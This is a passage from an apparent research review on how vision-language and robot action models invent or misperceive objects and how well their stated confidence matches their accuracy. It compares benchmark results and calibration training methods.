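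When an object was missing, more reasoning made the problem worse. GPT-5.4 Mini declined in 12.7% of such cases without reasoning and in 4.6% at the highest reasoning setting. HEAL's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that this happens because reasoning seems to help a model find a way to do the task, which leads to errors when the task is impossible. When the task was still possible, reasoning reduced errors from 5.2% to 0.2% with an extra object and from 20.0% to 7.8% with renamed objects. When the task was impossible, reasoning increased errors from 39.0% to 50.9% with a needed object removed and from 47.1% to 61.9% with an unrelated scene. In one example, a small model wrote that the washing machine was not on the list, then that it would include it because the task implied it.

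### What robot training does to answers about pictures

Training a VLM on robot data to make a VLA can also destroy its ability to answer questions. In *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, the yes/no test about objects in pictures, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone. The score still fell steeply when the training mixed in an equal amount of ordinary visual question data. Yu and colleagues conclude that the training overwrites what the model had learned about images.

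A score of 0.04% is too low to show that the model had begun to report objects that were not there. If the figure is accuracy, guessing would give about 50%, and a model that answered "yes" or "no" could score near zero only by identifying the right answer and giving the opposite. If the figure is F1, a model that almost always answered "no" would also score near zero. So the model had either stopped giving usable answers or stopped saying "yes".

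*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar zeros. OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, scored 0 on 10 of 12 tests of visual understanding, including MMStar, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would give about 25%. On MMBench, another multiple-choice test, OpenVLA scored 0 in English but 43.0 in Chinese, while the VLM it came from scored 66.2 in English and 55.7 in Chinese. These results suggest that the form of OpenVLA's answers caused the zeros, since a model that had lost its understanding of pictures should have failed in both languages.

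Hancock and colleagues' own method avoids most of the loss. It describes each movement in ordinary words, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters", so that robot data resembles the text the model already knows. The researchers then trained Gemma-3-12B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. The resulting VLA, VLM2VLA, kept over 85% of the original model's performance on the visual tests.

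LoRA training probably preserved these abilities, rather than the use of words to describe movements. A version with the same LoRA training but rarely used tokens in place of digits kept its scores about as well. LoRA also protected the text abilities of the language models that Tu and colleagues trained on images. The wording did affect the robot's behaviour. When told to pick up the item above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, VLM2VLA succeeded 60% of the time and the version with rarely used tokens 30%. None of these tests measures how often a model invents objects, so they show that a VLA can keep its ability to answer, but not that it confabulates less.

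### Repeating a trained movement

Tests of VLAs commonly use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which the test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed those scenes. A robot that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket picked up alphabet soup placed where the dressing had been. With the bottle removed, the arm made the same grasping motion in the air. Given the instruction "fdsgfdsgsd", it still reached for the salad dressing. These are single examples without error rates, but they illustrate memorised movement.

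A VLA has little need for the instruction to fit its training data. *LangForce* (2026) compared a model trained with instructions to one trained on camera images alone. On 24 familiar tasks, the model without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, close to the 47.8% for the model with them. If each scene always goes with the same task, a model can choose the movement from the scene alone.

Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, provide rates for missing objects. They left the LIBERO scenes as they were but changed the instruction to name an object or destination that was not there. The table shows how often eight VLAs completed the original task, in per cent:

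| Model | Original instruction | Instruction naming something absent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.8 | 32.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0 | 79.0 |
| π0 | 92.0 | 66.0 |
| π0-FAST | 77.3 | 45.2 |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 76.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 93.8 | 78.5 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.2 | 76.4 |
| UniVLA | 79.8 | 60.2 |

On average, the robots carried out the original task 64.3% of the time, although nobody had asked for it. This might help a person who misnames an object, but a VLA gives no sign that it has substituted one thing for another.

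The remaining trials do not show that the robots recognised the problem. Hou and colleagues looked at cases, across all their kinds of faulty instruction, in which a robot completed the task with a valid instruction and failed with a faulty one. They compared the paths of the gripper in the two trials:

similarity = exp(−average distance between the paths / 10 cm)

Over the first 20 actions, the average similarity was between 0.65 and 0.85, depending on the model, corresponding to paths about 2 to 4 centimetres apart. Both trials started from the same position, so some similarity was inevitable. The strength of the movements is better evidence. It fell by only 13% to 37% on average, whereas it would have fallen by 100% if the robot had refused by staying still. Individual trials varied widely, but the researchers call the overall pattern failed persistence.

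Telling the VLAs to check the instruction first did not help them as it helped planners. With this warning, π0-FAST's rate of completing the original task after a faulty instruction fell by 20.8 percentage points, but its success rate with valid instructions fell by 38.8 points, so the warning had disrupted the model's behaviour in general. A VLA also has no way to decline in words unless its developers add one.

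### Language, vision and remembered places

A robot arm that goes to the wrong place may be responding to the scene, the instruction or where the object was during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* by recording where the gripper first closed under six vision-language-action models. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. With five of the models, the gripper closed almost exclusively where the requested object had been during training. With the sixth, π0.5, it usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

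In the other test, the researchers left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still made the memorised movement to the place that the scene's original task required, and the instruction had little effect. The instruction did change the movement of π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5, but the arm went to where the requested object had been in its own training scenes, not to where it was in the camera image. In all six models, the current image usually had less influence on the movement than what the model had learned in training.

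This does not always mean the model failed to find the object. In π0.5, attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position. The model does badly on visual questions, scoring 21.7 on MMStar in Hancock and colleagues' tests, so its answers don't reliably show what it can still locate.

Attention alone is weak evidence, so Zhang and colleagues blocked the two routes by which the instruction can affect π0.5's movements. In one, the image patches take in the object's name, and the part of the model that produces movements then reads those patches. In the other, that part reads the instruction directly. By a stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model was therefore using the object's current position,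 but the direct route steered the arm towards the remembered position.

In the original scenes, blocking the direct route left 199 of 200 reaches intact. In those scenes, both routes lead to the same place, so training never penalises the shortcut.

The researchers' remedy resembles contrastive decoding, but applies it to each route separately. At each step, the model predicts a velocity v, which determines the next movements:

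new v = v + 5 × (effect of the image route) − (effect of the direct route)

A route's effect is the change in v when the researchers block that route. On the tests with swapped objects, the new correction raised π0.5's rate of reaching the right object from 22.0% to 52.6% and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. An earlier method, which contrasts the model's predictions with and without the whole instruction, strengthens both routes together. It raised the reaching rate only to 26.6% and lowered success on the original tasks to 87.7%. The new correction can only strengthen evidence that the model already has. Neither half of it helped with barbecue sauce, for which the model's attention showed little preference for the right object.

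### Whether feedback corrects the error

A robot receives new evidence as it works, which could correct a false start. π0.5 carries out only five movements before it receives new camera images, and this seems to help over short distances. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects and left their old positions empty, π0.5 reached all of those moved up to 20 centimetres, 55% of those moved 20 to 30 centimetres and 24% of those moved farther. For π0, the rates were 42.5%, 0% and 0%.

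Zhang and colleagues suggest that new images help π0.5 refine a movement but not redirect it. The part of the model that produces movements attends less to objects farther from the gripper. Once the shortcut has sent the arm to the wrong place, new images may help it grasp something there but have little influence on where it goes next. The distance results fit this explanation, although larger moves are also harder for other reasons.

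Planners can receive feedback in words. Chakraborty and colleagues gave three models a second attempt after an unsuitable plan. General feedback told the model that its response was inconsistent with the scene, while specific feedback listed the objects that were missing. These are the shares of missing objects that the plans named when the scene was unrelated to the task, in per cent:

| Model | No feedback | General feedback | Specific feedback |
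|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5 | 59.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.8 | 60.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 70.7 | 55.4 | 42.4 |

Specific feedback worked much better, but the models still named a quarter or more of the objects that the feedback had listed as missing. When the only conflict was an extra object in the instruction, the same feedback reduced errors to between 0% and 5.3%. The models easily dropped an object the task did not need, but often kept one the task required. The feedback also came from researchers who knew what was in the scene. A robot would have to reliably detect a missing object before it could give its planner this feedback.

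In VLM2VLA, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checks the result after each set of movements and determines whether the robot repeats the current step or goes on to the next. This can catch a failed grasp. But VLM2VLA plans all its steps from the first image and does not revise them, so if a step involves an object that is not there, the robot can only repeat that step or move on.

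## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy on images

If a model miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog but gives only 40% confidence in its answer, the error is not a confabulation, because the user can see that the answer may be wrong. The stated confidence is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the answers it gives with 40% confidence are right.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, typically ten, and calculate

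ECE = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 60 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 points in the first group and 5 points in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the model's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175, an average gap of 17.5 points.

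A model can be well calibrated without being accurate, and without its confidence helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that guesses on balanced yes/no questions and always says it is 50% sure has an expected calibration error (ECE) of about zero. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model in the example scores 0.5, which is chance level.

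ECE can also improve just because the questions are easier. If a model's stated confidence is always 97%, its ECE is the gap between 97% and its accuracy. Easier questions raise accuracy and shrink that gap, even though the stated confidence still doesn't indicate which answers are likely to be wrong.

### Stated confidence and token probability

Stated confidence is a number the model writes, such as "80%", while token probability is the probability the network assigns to the words of its answer. Many chatbots return only text, so their users see only stated confidence.

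A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its accuracy on images. In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the rank correlation between stated confidence and accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions about absent objects was 0.70 for InternVL2 but only 0.11 for Qwen2-VL. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small text models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, and their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence does.

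Token probabilities are also flawed, because they depend on the form of the answer. *RAMP* (2026) reports that the expected calibration error of one small vision-language model on POPE rose from 0.056 to 0.096 when the researchers changed only how they read off its yes or no answer.

### Overconfidence on visual questions

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step, answer a question and state their confidence as a percentage. The questions covered college subjects, educational videos, facts about things in pictures, and mathematics with diagrams. Of the ten main models, five were ordinary VLMs, three reasoned in text before answering, and two, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, could also use images in their reasoning.

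These are some of the calibration errors, with accuracy in per cent in brackets:

| Model | MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | Visual SimpleQA (facts) | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.047 (73.7) | 0.085 (73.6) | 0.242 (50.0) | 0.111 (56.0) |
| o4-mini | 0.174 (68.7) | 0.069 (66.5) | 0.388 (48.5) | 0.327 (52.4) |
| o1 | 0.245 (70.4) | 0.145 (70.6) | 0.474 (46.7) | 0.447 (51.0) |
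| GPT-4.1 | 0.321 (65.0) | 0.275 (67.1) | 0.485 (47.9) | 0.535 (43.0) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.392 (53.8) | 0.371 (49.6) | 0.466 (49.9) | 0.580 (40.8) |

For the eight models that do not reason with images, calibration error exceeded 0.25 in 47 of 56 results, and the models were overconfident. o3's error stayed below 0.25 on every test. Its higher accuracy explains little of this difference. On MathVision, o3 was only 5 points more accurate than o1, but its calibration error was 34 points lower, so it must have stated much lower confidence.

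Xuan and colleagues credit reasoning with images for the improvement. Their comparison cannot establish this, because o3 and o4-mini differ from the other models in much more than their use of images. Both come from one company, which has not published the details of their training. They were also the best calibrated of the ten models on the same study's text problems, so they may be better calibrated in general. And o4-mini, which also reasons with images, did nearly as badly on MathVista as some ordinary VLMs. A fair test would compare a single model with and without the ability to manipulate images.

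### The same content in words and in pictures

The direct way to find out whether perception helps is to ask the same question with the evidence once in words and once in a picture. Few experiments have done this and measured calibration. Xuan and colleagues did so with IsoBench, in which a mathematical function appears as a graph or a formula, and a chess game as a picture of the board or a list of moves. These are the overall calibration errors for six of the models:

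| Model | Picture | Text |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.412 | 0.198 |

Of the ten models, all except o3 were worse calibrated with pictures. The gap was widest in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B's calibration error was 0.353 with graphs and 0.008 with formulas. The formulas were easy for the models, so their high confidence was justified, but they were just as confident when they had to read a graph. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 53.7% of all the picture questions correctly. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 97%.

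Kim and colleagues found that LLaVA was worse calibrated than its backbone on text questions, but better calibrated when given photographs than when given written descriptions of them. They asked it 4,500 questions about photographs and measured its confidence from token probabilities. With the photographs, accuracy was 88.3% and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.088. With the descriptions instead, accuracy fell to 72.3% and ECE rose to 0.254. When an image generator drew a new picture from each description, accuracy recovered to 84.4% and ECE fell to 0.149, although the new pictures could contain no information about the original photographs beyond what was in the descriptions.

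Kim and colleagues conclude that visual input is itself important for reliable confidence. In a simpler reading of their figures, LLaVA's confidence seems to have barely changed while its accuracy varied by up to 16 points. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, which here comes to 97% for the photograph, 98% for the description and 99% for the drawing. LLaVA also wrote the descriptions itself without knowing the questions, so it could have left out details that the questions asked about.

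The two experiments therefore conflict less than they appear to. The models' confidence was high with either version of the input, so they were better calibrated with the one that made them more accurate. That was the photograph in one experiment, because it contains more than its description, and the formula in the other, because it is easier to use than its graph. Images can reduce overconfidence by supplying evidence that makes more answers right, but neither experiment suggests that they make most models better at recognizing when they are wrong.

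Pictures can be harder to use for reasons other than reading errors. Xuan and colleagues also printed whole questions inside images, which worsened both accuracy and calibration, even for o3 and o4-mini. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), which does not measure calibration, found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could transcribe passages printed in images almost perfectly but used them differently from the same passages in plain text.

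Not every model is more overconfident about images than about text. *UniJev* (2026) describes a model that was nearly always right on image questions when its confidence was between 90% and 95%, but was right on only 70% of the few text questions where its confidence was above 95%. The image and text questions were different, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the images.

### Before and after multimodal training

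A before-and-after comparison bears more directly on whether training causes overconfidence. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Uncertainty*, compared four VLMs with their backbones on text questions from MMLU, using token probabilities:

| Backbone and VLM | Accuracy before and after (%) | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LLaVA-7B | 37.5, 42.1 | 0.213, 0.224 |
| Vicuna-13B, LLaVA-13B | 41.4, 43.1 | 0.253, 0.308 |
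| LLaMA2-13B-Chat, LLaVA-LLaMA2 | 40.0, 40.7 | 0.267, 0.229 |
| Qwen-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat | 42.4, 50.0 | 0.134, 0.099 |

In one study that compared language models with their multimodal versions, calibration got worse in two pairs and better in two, and the researchers concluded that multimodal training has little effect on it. Kim and colleagues found that LLaVA-7B's calibration error was twice Vicuna-7B's, and that the error rose from 0.034 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.078 for its VLM. The two studies also differ on whether LLaVA-7B is more accurate than Vicuna-7B, so differences in prompts or question choice probably explain part of the conflict.

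Where calibration gets worse, it may be easy to fix. Kim and colleagues rescaled LLaVA's probabilities with a single number, which they fitted on 500 separate questions. This reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.095 without changing any answers.

Visual instruction tuning raises confidence on questions about images. Chen and colleagues tested LLaVA-13B before this stage, when only its connector had been trained, and again afterwards. Accuracy on MMBench rose from 63.6% to 74.1%, while average confidence rose from 42.3% to 83.6%. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.235 to 0.101, but only because the model went from strong underconfidence to milder overconfidence. Overconfidence is worse for a user worried about confabulation, and ECE does not distinguish it from underconfidence.

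### Separating what the model saw from what it concluded

A single confidence score cannot show whether a model is unsure about the picture or about its reasoning. Xuan and colleagues tried asking for the two separately, with a prompt that tells the model to describe the picture and rate its confidence in the description before answering the question. On the picture version of IsoBench, this prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.431 to 0.365 and raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%, so about half of the improvement in calibration came from better answers.

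Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, built the same separation into training. The model describes the picture, reasons, and rates its confidence in each part from 0 to 10. After rescaling to run from 0 to 1, the visual score v and the reasoning score r combine as

combined confidence = 2vr / (v + r)

With visual confidence v = 0.2 and reasoning confidence r = 1, the combined confidence is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.6. The formula keeps the combined confidence low when the model perceives the image poorly, even if its reasoning is flawless.

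Reinforcement learning then maximises

reward = correct − 2 × (combined confidence − correct)² − 0.4 × (v − visual certainty)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first squared term is smallest on average when the combined confidence equals the true chance of being right, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating.

The last term is hard to estimate because nobody has labelled whether the model perceived each picture correctly. Xiao and colleagues estimate visual certainty from the model's own predictions. They hide 80% of the image patches and measure how much the predicted words of the description change (the divergence D). They also measure how spread out the predictions are with the full picture (the entropy H). Their estimate, log D − log H, is high when the description depends on the picture and the predictions are concentrated on a few words.

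The estimate relies on how a model's description changes when the picture is removed, which is only a rough substitute for correct perception. A model can confidently misread a picture, and its description will still change without it. When Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 descriptions, the estimate separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746. The researchers also rescale the estimate within each batch of training examples, so a target of 0.5 means average certainty for that batch rather than a 50% chance of having seen correctly.

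These are the average results for Qwen3-VL-4B on 13 tests:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.6 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Trained with one confidence score | 70.4 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two scores, no target for visual confidence | 70.1 | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Two scores with the visual target | 71.5 | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full method | 72.7 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

The full method also adjusts the penalty for wrong answers word by word, increasing it for words in the description that have low visual certainty. Most of the fall in ECE came from rewarding calibration, which earlier methods for text models already did. Splitting the score made no difference until the visual part had its own target. The original model's AUROC was close to 0.5, so its stated confidence was almost useless for spotting errors.

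Xiao and colleagues then removed the pictures from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems. The original model's average confidence fell only from 92.6% to 69.8%. It fell from 93.7% to 53.2% in the model trained with one score, and from 83.4% to 21.8% in the model trained with the full method. The full method was a large improvement, but the model trained with it was still somewhat overconfident when it had the pictures, answering 75.3% of the problems correctly with an average confidence of 83.4%.

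The researchers reviewed 1,000 examples by hand to see which errors remained. Among wrong answers with a combined confidence above 0.4, visual hallucination was the most common cause, ahead of faulty reasoning and reliance on prior expectations. That threshold is low, since a wrong answer given with 45% confidence is hardly a confident error. Still, the result suggests that misperception is the hardest type of mistake for models to detect, even after training that targets it.

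### Training on degraded objects

Zhao and colleagues supplied a visual target in a different way, by damaging the pictures themselves. They took existing questions and answers about images, located the object in question, and covered only that object with random noise. The amount of noise depended on a confidence label c:

noise steps = maximum steps × (1 − c/100)

The object is clear at a label of 100% and has the most noise at 0%. The model learned to state the label, c, when asked how certain it was about the answer. Preference training then taught it to prefer c to 100 − c.

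Training on pictures with noise added to specific areas reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on POPE's adversarial questions from 0.477 to 0.395 for Qwen2-VL, from 0.379 to 0.240 for Phi-3.5-vision and from 0.185 to 0.129 for InternVL2. Calibration did not improve when the noise covered the whole picture or when the training pictures had no noise. For Qwen2-VL, the training also raised the correlation between stated confidence and token probability from 0.11 to 0.37.

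The remaining errors are large, and InternVL2 was better calibrated before training than the other two models were after it. One reason may be that the labels are arbitrary. Adding half the maximum noise to a picture of a steak does not give a model a 50% chance of recognising it, so a model that learns the labels perfectly could still be miscalibrated. The method also teaches models to doubt objects that are hard to see, whereas POPE's false positives involve objects that are absent from the picture, which may be perfectly clear.

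### Declining when the evidence is missing or misleading

Confidence is most useful when it leads a model to decline to answer. A model that is 97% confident in everything has little basis for declining, even when wrong answers are penalized.

Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models decline at the right times. Their 2,775 questions require outside knowledge, and most come with a picture. The models received documents or images that might contain the answer, along with instructions to rely only on that evidence. In one condition, all the material was relevant. In another, it was all misleading, so the right response was to decline. These are results for six of the 19 models in the published comparison, in per cent:

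| Model | Relevant evidence: right | Relevant evidence: declined | Misleading evidence: declined | Misleading evidence: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.1 | 14.3 | 61.2 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 26.3 | 76.1 | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.1 | 41.7 | 88.3 | 11.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 42.6 | 47.1 | 83.8 | 15.6 |
| Ovis2-34B | 66.5 | 6.7 | 38.7 | 58.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 54.9 | 3.5 | 14.5 | 81.0 |

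Claude Opus 4 looks much safer than GPT-5 when the evidence is misleading, but it also declined to answer far more often when the evidence contained the answer. Both models declined 47 percentage points more often with misleading evidence than with useful evidence, so they were about equally good at distinguishing the two, and Claude was more cautious overall. LLaVA-OneVision's difference was only 11 points, so it could hardly distinguish useful evidence from misleading evidence.

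Mixing relevant and misleading evidence doubled GPT-5's share of wrong answers, from 12.6% to 25.5%, though the model declined to answer about as often as before. These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce because the researchers kept only questions that four open models had answered wrongly without any documents. They also counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, even if the model had just picked the wrong document.

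Stricter instructions to decline affected models differently. With misleading evidence, they raised Mistral-Small's rate of declining from 57.6% to 98.2%, but its accuracy with mixed evidence fell from 57.7% to 9.2%. Ovis2-16B's rate of declining rose from 5.7% to 62.3%, while its accuracy fell only from 57.9% to 50.9%.

Moratelli and colleagues also varied whether the misleading material was text or pictures. When the correct evidence was a picture, misleading text lowered accuracy more than misleading pictures did in all three models tested, which they describe as text overriding vision. But with misleading text instead of misleading pictures, the share of wrong answers fell from 71.4% to 16.3% for Keye-1.5-8B and from 13.9% to 7.9% for Claude Opus 4, because both models declined to answer more often. This points to a milder effect, since the text kept both models from using the correct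 picture but mostly led them to give no answer rather than a false one.
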